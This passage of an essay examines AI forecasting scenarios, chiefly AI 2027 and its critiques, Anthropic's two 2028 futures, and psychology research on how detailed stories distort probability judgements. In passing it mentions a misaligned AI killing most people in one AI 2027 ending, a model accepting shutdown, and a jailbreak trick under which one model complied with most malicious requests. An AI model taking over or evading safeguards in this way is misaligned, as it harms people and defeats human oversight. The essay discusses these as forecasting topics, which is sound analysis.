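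Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* used the supplements to identify where the reviewer disagreed with the group. The reviewer largely agreed that superhuman coders would arrive, some time between 2027 and 2035, but strongly disagreed about how useful they would be. In the supplement, the group estimated that these coders would make AI research five times as fast. The reviewer estimated 1.2 to 3 times, because researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on, and extra coders would have to share the same chips.

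This disagreement is about one number, so it is easier to investigate than a general feeling that the story is far-fetched. METR has since estimated that progress at Anthropic sped up by a factor of 1.9, mostly because of AI that is not yet a superhuman coder. If that estimate is right, the bottom of the reviewer's range is probably too low.

### What titotal found in the code

The group also published the code for its timelines model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and found problems that few readers of the story could have suspected.

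The first was the curve with shrinking doubling times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Like the OECD's accelerating path, the curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon after a fixed time, whatever the starting horizon. That time is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, which ends before the close of 2028. When one Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also treated the 10% as certain, although few other numbers affected the result as much.

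Another fault was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug. If AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder, the authors meant the multiplier to be 1.87 halfway there, but the code gave 3.06.

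The supplement's second model was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The code never used that curve, because the forecasters had typed in their own dates. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the dates in one of the supplement's tables. The authors had also widely shared a graph that did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model well.

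titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The critique ends by objecting to people who base life decisions on such models, which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*.

The group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that fixing the speed-up bug moved Lifland's median in the simpler model by about nine months. All the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group liked the six curves and said that section could have appeared on its own blog, but rejected the conclusion about life decisions. It argues that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to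 make some assumption about when AGI will come, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

They also kept the curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. One reason is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point. Another is that long tasks mostly need general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do a 100-year task would need to learn little more to do a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones takes many separate skills. titotal doubts this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

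The argument from infinity shows at most that growth must speed up eventually. It gives no reason to think that growth had begun to speed up by 2025, or that 10% is the right rate. On that point titotal seems right, and Lifland himself told Filan that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

### The exchange with *AI as Normal Technology*

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay with a rival hypothesis. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. On this view, the effect of AI is limited much more by how fast people and organisations can adopt it safely than by how capable it is in a laboratory.

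The two sides argued in public for months. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a guide to their views in which they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two positions.

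In July 2025, members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought them together to write the joint essay, which Asterisk published that November. It lists eleven points of agreement, but several contain a dispute. "Strong AGI" in the table means AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people.

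| Subject | Both sides | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade | It will probably arrive within a decade | Developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | Some are good evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research | A high score does not mean that AI can do the job |
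| Everyday errors | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| Safety | Nobody has solved alignment, and it should not be the only defence | Strong AGI needs alignment, because other controls will fail | Other controls will help to manage the effects of AI |
| AI that improves AI | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous | AI research by AI could bring very rapid gains | Outside bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, would hold it back |

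This overlap is useful for a government. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in the civil service, so a minister can act on those without first deciding who is right. But the overlap also makes the two hypotheses hard to test. If both predict much the same for the next few years, little that happens in those years will show which is right. The two groups said they were working together on measures that would distinguish between their futures sooner.

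Narayanan and Kapoor already give one such test in their essay, where they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself in a continuing loop. METR found that AI use caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which is a step in that direction, though speeding up researchers is still a long way from making them unnecessary.

The comparison is also a little unfair to *AI 2027*. It gives specific months and numbers, so a critic can go through it line by line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years, and nobody can check that soon.

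### The most likely year and the middle year

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, the single year in which they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Many readers took the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were later. According to Asterisk, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031.

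The two measures come apart when a distribution is skewed, with a long tail on one side. The made-up forecast below has this shape.

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 22%, or about 2% a year | 85% |
| After 2040 or never | 15% | 100% |

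The mode is 2027, which has a 20% chance, more than any other single year. The median is 2029, because the running total first passes 50% in that year. Somebody with this forecast can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year and also say there is a 70% chance that AGI comes later or never. If they moved six percentage points from 2028 to the last row, the median would become 2030 but the mode would still be 2027.

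Forecasts of AI tend to have this shape because progress can be delayed by many years but can't arrive before today. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the timelines supplement, explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that its overall median was about a year later than its model's because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or a leading company might stumble. Each would slow progress, so a scenario in which none of them happens will reach its ending early.

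The gap between two median dates can also differ from the median time between the events. Lifland told Filan that his median for an AI that automates coding was three years earlier than his median for one that beats top experts at everything, yet his median for the time between the two was only about 1.25 years. This is because adding two uncertain periods with long tails gives a median longer than the sum of their separate medians. A reader who subtracted one date from the other would think he expected a much slower takeoff than he did.

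The date in AI 2027 was originally Kokotajlo's median: when the group began writing in early 2024, he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by 2027. His median had moved later by the time they published, but Lifland said that shifting the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and the whole team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year. He accepts that the name was one reason people focused on the date more than the team had expected. On balance he thinks it did some good, since many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the message.

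A story needs a date, and the most likely year is a reasonable choice, but the presentation of AI 2027 is harder to defend. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario their "best guess" on its front page and put the difference between mode and median in the footnotes. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarised the forecast as an intelligence explosion in 2027, with no probability attached. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues finally added a front-page note explaining that they didn't know when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. By then the medians had already moved further out, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later brought them slightly closer.

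Readers can misunderstand the ending in the same way. AI kills almost everyone in the branch that the authors considered more likely, but this doesn't mean they thought a misaligned AI would probably do so. Lifland puts the chance below 50%, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. He thinks such an AI would need very few resources to keep people alive, and might care about them slightly.

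Even a clear label may not stop people from attributing a forecast to the wrong person. The group's later forecasting website at first showed results using Lifland's numbers, with his name beside the graphs. Journalists still reported them as Kokotajlo's, because he is better known, and the group changed the display to show results using Kokotajlo's numbers.

### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

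*AI 2027* states that it aims for accuracy and isn't recommending anything. Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, has a different purpose. Its two scenarios show what the company thinks will happen if the US government adopts the policies Anthropic wants, and what it thinks will happen otherwise.

In the first scenario, the US government stops the smuggling of advanced chips to China, blocks Chinese companies from using such chips in foreign data centres, and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. It also acts against distillation, which means training a model on answers collected from a rival's model. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and democracies have time to set the rules for AI. In the second scenario, the government leaves the loopholes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state adopts them faster, and cheap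 Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

Anthropic's case rests mainly on computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also argues that a close race would pressure American and Chinese companies to skip safety work, and that Chinese developers already do less of it. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

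Anthropic acknowledges that some observers worry export controls will push China to build its own chip industry faster, and that others worry scarcity will force Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. It replies that years of heavy state spending have not produced competitive chips, and that finding better methods itself takes a lot of computing power.

In its choice of scenarios, Anthropic also assumes the link between policy and outcome that it needs to prove. Two policies and two outcomes make four combinations, but Anthropic describes only the two in which its policies work or their absence does harm. It omits the future in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway, and the one in which they stay as they are and the American lead survives.

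The bad scenario is also less of a change than it sounds. Anthropic estimates that American models were at least several months ahead at the time of writing, and in this scenario they are still a few months ahead in 2028. The danger comes from how much more powerful all the models have become and how quickly China puts them to use. The company's introduction describes Chinese firms as "even overtaking America", but that does not happen in the scenario.

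Anthropic also has a stake in the outcome. It competes with Chinese developers, says that they copy American models, and asks the government to promote American AI abroad. None of this makes its argument wrong, and the company knows more than most outsiders about how useful extra computing power is. But its position is a good example of why Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

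Even so, an outsider can learn a lot about Anthropic's views from what the two scenarios have in common. In both, transformative AI has arrived by 2028, so the company treats that as settled enough to plan around. Neither includes a treaty that limits how capable AI may become. *AI 2040* also relies on control of chips, but in that scenario the United States and China control them jointly so that both can slow down. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to use chip controls to get further ahead, and expects a large lead to make talks with China on safety more productive. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by contrast, American leaders with a lead decide they have no reason to stop.

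The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technology, built *AI Pathways* (2025) from interviews with people of differing views. This approach makes it harder for one organisation's interests to shape the result. It also makes the result harder to question, because a critic who dislikes an assumption may not find anyone who believes in the composite future as a whole.

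### Effects on readers and on the future

A published scenario can change the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues discuss this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of AGI forecasting. A warning that leads governments to act may prevent the disaster and then look mistaken. A story about an arms race could equally persuade each side that the other is already racing. Anthropic openly tried to use this effect in its paper, publishing the second scenario in the hope of making it false.

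The documented effects of *AI 2027* so far are on people. Within a few weeks, the website had almost a million visitors, and team members had given talks at Harvard and at OpenAI, the kind of company the story is about. Lifland told Filan that people were entering AI safety because of the scenario, and titotal reported that it had influenced people's life decisions. This could eventually affect how AI develops, but there is no good evidence so far that the story made any company or government speed up or slow down.

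There is also very little evidence that scenarios leave outsiders better informed. Lifland thinks that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably understand the danger more clearly than those who came another way, but he has no comparison to support this. He was disappointed that so little good work built on the story, given the attention it received. The detailed critiques came from unusually determined readers, one of whom was willing to read the code in their spare time, so they are weak evidence of what the other million readers learned.

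It would not be difficult to test how well a scenario conveys its authors' views. Researchers could give one group of readers the story, another a table of the authors' probabilities and a third a plain summary of their reasoning, then question all three groups a week later. Nobody seems to have done this for *AI 2027* or for the OECD and UK scenarios. Researchers would need to ask readers what they think the authors believe as well as what they now believe themselves, because a gripping story could easily change readers' minds while leaving them wrong about its authors' views.

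## How detailed stories affect judgements of probability

A gripping scenario can leave readers thinking that its events are more likely than its authors believe. Critics argue that storytelling itself causes this. A story comes true only if everything in it happens, so each added detail gives it another way to be wrong. Yet a well-chosen detail, such as a motive or a cause, makes the story easier to believe. If both points hold, adding such details to a bare prediction lowers its probability while raising readers' estimate of it.

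The first point is arithmetic, but the second is a claim about human judgement. Psychologists have tested that claim since the 1970s, and only some of their results support the critics.

### What each added detail costs

A claim that several things will all happen is a conjunction, and it can never be more probable than any one of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Let A be "the United States and China sign a treaty on AI" and B be "both keep to it for ten years". Every future in which A and B happen is also a future in which A happens. Futures in which the two countries sign and then cheat count only towards A.

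The exact figure is P(A) × P(B given A), where the second term is the chance of B once A has happened. By the same rule, if each of ten steps in a story is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With five such steps the chance is about 33%, and with twenty it is about 1%. A reader could therefore be right to find every step of a twenty-step story convincing and still greatly overestimate the chance of the whole story.

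Adding a detail to a story cannot make it more probable, but some details barely lower its probability. If a company in the story trains a giant model, for example, its huge electricity bill follows from the training. The rule also applies only when comparing a story with a shorter version of itself. Ten pages about AI progress continuing at its present pace could easily be more probable than the sentence "AI progress will stop tomorrow", so length alone is a poor reason to dismiss a scenario.

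### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would completely suspend diplomatic relations that year.

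The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it is the first with an invasion added. But *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that the forecasters who read about the invasion gave an average probability more than three times as high. Two other pairs of questions produced smaller differences in the same direction. The question about floods went to 245 Canadian students. The averages in the table are geometric means, which keep a few large answers from dominating many tiny ones.

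| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes the flood | 3.1% |

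Tversky and Kahneman think that people judge probability by how naturally one event leads to another, and rarely list the possibilities and add them up. A diplomatic break seems a likely response to an invasion, and this strong link raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen, although the invasion itself is unlikely.

Adding a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman, once convicted of smuggling, who was under police investigation, and asked 171 students to rank the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Half the students saw the option that he had killed an employee, while the other half were also given a motive, to stop the employee talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than his being a drug addict, compared with 50% of the group given the motive. In similar problems, a motive tended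 to raise the estimate when it explained the act, was fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind at once, which are qualities that scenario writers look for in causes.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. No forecaster saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps those asked only about a diplomatic break couldn't think of what might cause one, and the mention of Poland reminded the others of a real danger. In that case, the first group's average of 0.14% was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong.

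However, people also make the error when they see both options together, which a forgotten possibility cannot explain. In one case, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Students also made the error when money was at stake. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65% of those who played for real money bet on a sequence of six rolls that contained one of the other options, a sequence of five, even though the shorter sequence would have won whenever the longer one did.

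Small changes to the question made this error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages in the heart-attack problem, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many out of 100 men, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The publisher of an AI scenario could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 futures that start from today, estimate in how many the two governments sign a treaty, and only then estimate in how many they sign one and keep it.

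### Tetlock's experts imagine the end of Canada

A single story can make one future seem too likely. Using a set of stories to give the alternatives equal attention may not correct this. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried it with political experts, they came to overestimate the likelihood of every future.

Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes generally made better forecasts.

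Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their initial probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered more specific futures that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness between the two sides. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the probabilities for these futures added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes.

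Forecasters can easily raise the probability of an outcome without noticing, just by splitting it into detailed scenarios. For example, an expert might give Canada a 20% chance of breaking up and an 80% chance of staying together. The expert then thinks of eight ways it could break up, finds each believable and gives each 10%, but lowers the chance of staying together only to 78%. The total is now 158%. Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up has risen from 20% to 51%.

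Tetlock's experts had to adjust their probabilities at the end to add up to 100%, but Collins reports that the foxes did not return to their original estimates and that their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. A second exercise, on the Japanese economy, showed the same tendency. In a summary on Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that the exercises led experts to raise their probabilities for events that then failed to happen, and that foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. These specialists probably knew enough to imagine a believable route to almost any outcome. Tetlock thought that, as the stories grew more vivid, it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed most of the stories.

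The totals of 158% and 209% are stronger evidence than the loss of accuracy, because probabilities that should add up to 100% are wrong whatever happened in Quebec. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to score badly on accuracy. But the separatists lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point, and with a slightly different vote the same exercise might have looked like good preparation.

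*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that intelligence analysts also change their estimates when a question divides a possibility into parts, whether or not they were trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses. Officials who work with AI scenarios may well do the same. The Brussels set described earlier has ten endings, and an official who found each one believable enough to give it a 15% chance would have assigned 150% in total.

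### When scenarios make people less sure

Believing too many futures could still be better than believing only one. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, they are usually far too confident. *Unpacking the Future* reports that only 50% to 60% of such ranges contain it. Scenario planners have long hoped that imagining several futures would lead people to give wider ranges.

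In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Schoemaker asked business students to give ranges for quantities that mattered to a strategic issue of their choice, such as profit margins or market share. The students widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker did not claim that they had become better at probability. He argued that scenarios offset overconfidence by using other biases, including the tendency to find detailed stories too believable.

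Schoemaker therefore accepts the critics' account of the psychology but draws the opposite conclusion. If a manager is too sure that sales will grow, a vivid story about falling sales may seem likelier than it should and still bring the manager's overall view closer to the truth. This depends on the two errors being roughly similar in size, which nothing guarantees. Schoemaker's experiment also had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because someone asked them to think again.

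In a controlled experiment reported in Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, 186 people read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and two conflicting scenarios left them just as confident as one did.

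But Kuhn and Sniezek also found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were about the quantity itself, which they measured separately from confidence. Someone may give a wide range for the murder rate in fifty years and still feel very sure that the range is right. Schoemaker measured ranges, which may explain part of the conflict between the findings. His students also knew their subject better than psychology undergraduates knew Chicago's murder rate.

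Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied executives, officials and other transport experts at three workshops for American agencies, whereas neither of the earlier experiments involved people who make such decisions for a living. The experts judged whether to build particular roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Each worked through one scenario with a group in the morning, then saw all three or four scenarios and discussed how the investments fared in each.

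Scenarios can evidently change experts' judgements without lowering their average confidence. At one workshop, 70% of the judgements changed in some way between the first questionnaire and the last, but average confidence hardly changed, going from 81.1% to 81.4%. Some experts had become surer and others less sure. A second workshop gave much the same result.

The morning session had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about an investment that suited their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. When the investment looked wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% overall. The groups voted on which investments were useful or wasteful, so some of this may reflect opinions they already held. Still, it suggests that an official who reads only the UK's Take-Off scenario would come to prefer policies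 that make sense in Take-Off. Experts who had been certain beforehand were about half as likely as the rest to change their minds, so a single scenario may have the least effect on people with firm views, who most need to reconsider them.

### Why a matched pair can backfire

If a scenario shifts people's judgement towards the outcome it describes, an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario should cancel each other out. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, tested this with 68 business students, who forecast demand for phones and tablets from graphs of the past 20 weeks. One group saw only the graphs, and two other groups also read both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product.

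The correct forecast was always 125 units, because the researchers had built each graph from that number plus random noise. Students without scenarios missed it by 17 units on average, and those with scenarios missed by 23 or 24, depending on how strongly worded the scenarios were. A standard forecasting program missed by 11. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence, and nearly everyone in all three groups greatly underestimated how much demand varied.

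Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest point on the graph. If sales had just risen, the hopeful scenario seemed to explain the rise, and the gloomy one was easy to ignore. Readers of AI scenarios could react to new models in the same way. They might remember Take-Off after an impressive release and Slow Burn after a disappointing one, although either release could be a blip.

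The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, however, because the series were pure noise around a fixed level, so the stories could not contain useful information about the next week. A good AI scenario may include information missing from a trend line, such as a chip shortage or a planned law. The study shows that a balanced pair of stories does not automatically lead to balanced judgement, but it can't show how often the harm would outweigh the benefit when the stories are informative.

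Presenting two contrasting scenarios together can also exaggerate the difference between them. In two experiments on product demand and a stock index, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) compared people who forecast what would happen in a best or worst case with people who had also seen the opposite case. The second group gave more extreme forecasts and felt more confident about them. Seeing a gloomy scenario should not change a forecast for the hopeful one, since they describe separate futures. Anthropic's two futures for 2028 are a pair of this kind, so readers who see them together may think a policy matters more than they would after reading either one alone.

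### Better decisions without better probabilities

Scenarios have done better in studies that asked people to choose what to do. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) compared the method with the usual tools of strategic planning in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning had a more positive effect on decision quality and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for instance as a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just spent time on a careful method may overrate the results.

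*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) used a better measure. Participants chose a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a computer tool that presented the future as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those given scenarios more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the whole range of possible futures. This was largely because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

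At the third transport workshop, 27 experts chose between investment strategies that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of recommendations for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% after the experts had seen several scenarios. The workshop had no control group, so discussion with colleagues could explain some of the change. Even so, both studies suggest that people become less willing to commit fully to one future after considering several.

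The benefits of robustness don't always outweigh its drawbacks. A fishery manager who overrates the chance of a collapse may set catches too low for years, and a health department that overrates Take-Off may neglect ordinary software. A robust choice is most attractive when mistakes are serious and hard to reverse and nobody has good probabilities. Some AI decisions, such as whether to give an AI system control of critical infrastructure, fit that description better than most purchases do.

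### What makes the difference

These experiments suggest that the number of scenarios matters less than how people use them. A single scenario is risky because readers have no alternative to weigh against it. Yet students in two of the experiments read two opposing scenarios and became no less confident, apparently because they could choose the one they liked. Tetlock's experts considered many scenarios and believed too many of them.

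People make better judgements when the task requires them to consider the alternatives directly. Hu and Simmons (2019) cite several earlier studies in which telling people to consider other possibilities reduced overconfidence or improved accuracy. Haran, Moore and Morewedge divided the full range of possible answers into intervals and had people estimate a probability for each. This significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments, and people also considered a broader range of values in later questions without the intervals. *Unpacking the Future* reports a similar gain when professionals thought about the near future before the distant one.

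Those methods also divide the future into parts, as Tetlock's exercise did, but the parts are intervals of one quantity or periods of time, so the alternatives stay in view and none has a plot. Tetlock's branches were small stories, and the experts could add to them indefinitely. For AI, people could estimate when a system will first finish month-long software tasks by dividing probability among separate boxes for 2027, 2028, 2029, later and never. A reader who had just finished a scenario set in 2028 could then raise the probability for 2028 only by lowering it in another box.

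The wording of the instructions also affects people's judgements. Scenario planners usually ask for extreme but "plausible" outcomes because they think this frees people from considering what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked participants for low and high extremes of quantities such as British deaths from coronavirus. Some were told to keep the extremes "probable", some "plausible" and some "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave similar values, and only the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones.

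This is awkward for governments that build scenarios from plausible extremes. If the UK's Government Office for Science had asked for surprising extremes, its first set of scenarios might have lasted longer, although surprising answers are not necessarily accurate.

Training may also help. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of instruction about common errors of judgement improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts by 6% to 11%.

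### A story as one of a family

Defenders of detailed scenarios reply that a story represents many similar futures, and that nobody expects the exact version to come true. It can be likely that one of these futures will happen even if each is unlikely. Kokotajlo can therefore consider his exact story very unlikely and still think that something like it may well happen.

In the story with ten steps at 80% each, suppose only three steps matter to the conclusion and the other seven could go differently. The chance that those three all happen is about 51% (0.8³), compared with 11% for all ten. Names, months and the wording of a leaked memo can usually change without affecting the conclusion, so a critic who includes them all in the multiplication is attacking a claim the author never made.

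Specific stories also have a value that probability does not measure. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. A labour ministry can plan more easily around a story about the loss of office jobs in 2029 than around the safer claim that AI will affect employment.

A scenario can stand for a family of similar futures only if they share the feature that the author draws conclusions from. Readers can check this by changing one detail at a time and asking whether the ending still follows. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies could steal OpenBrain's model a few months later and the race would look much the same. The slowdown ending depends more on particular details, because it needs a clear leader and an AI that accepts being switched off. It therefore represents far fewer futures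 than the broader claim that AI speeds up AI research, and a probability estimate for one should not be used for the other.

The author also has to describe the family in advance, or almost any future with powerful AI and a worried government could later count as a member.

Defining the family of futures that a scenario represents does not stop its details from distorting probability estimates. In the Istanbul experiment, forecasters who were asked about an invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations between the superpowers gave a higher probability than those asked about a suspension alone, although the first event is one case of the second. A reader who accepts that *AI 2027* stands for many similar futures may still estimate the chance of all of them from how real this one feels.

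### Multiplying ten steps in 2023

Someone who knows that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions may try to correct for this by listing every step and multiplying the probabilities, but the result can be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by supposing that he had six stages to get through with a 50% chance at each. Trump won it the next year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

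*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an ambitious application of the method to AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that developers can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at a drug company and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, so neither was hostile to the technology. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

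| Condition, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Producers massively expand chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
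| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

If all ten figures are right and every condition is necessary, the answer is 0.4%. But multiplying ten probabilities tends to give a low answer. To reach even 10%, they would have to average about 79%, and to reach 50%, about 93%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a framework of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name two mistakes that would make it unfair.

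One mistake is to multiply the ordinary chance of each step instead of its chance once the earlier steps have succeeded. The difference can be large when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that AI research is easy, which would give each of ten steps a 95% chance, and a one-third chance that it is hard, which would give each step a 50% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each step has an 80% chance. Multiplying ten of these gives 11%, but the true chance that all ten succeed is (2/3 × 0.95¹⁰) + (1/3 × 0.5¹⁰), or about 40%. This is because each success makes it more likely that research is easy, so after nine successes the tenth step has a chance of nearly 95%.

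Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they avoided this mistake, and in several places they clearly tried to. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than we do today. They also expected AGI to make some obstacles worse, since alarmed governments might regulate and a threatened rival might start a war. Correlations between steps can lower the overall probability as well as raise it, so pointing out that the steps are correlated does not by itself show that 0.4% is too low.

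The estimate still seems to understate how much meeting some conditions would help to meet others. The third condition lowers the overall probability the most, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were pessimistic that AI would rapidly speed up progress in hardware. But costs also depend on software, and AI good enough to meet the first two conditions could probably help to write more efficient versions of itself. METR's estimate that AI caused most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic makes this link more credible than it was in 2023. Timing also connects the conditions. If developers met the technical conditions by 2033, a war in 2038 would come too late to stop them, but a single 70% probability for the whole period does not distinguish early success from late success.

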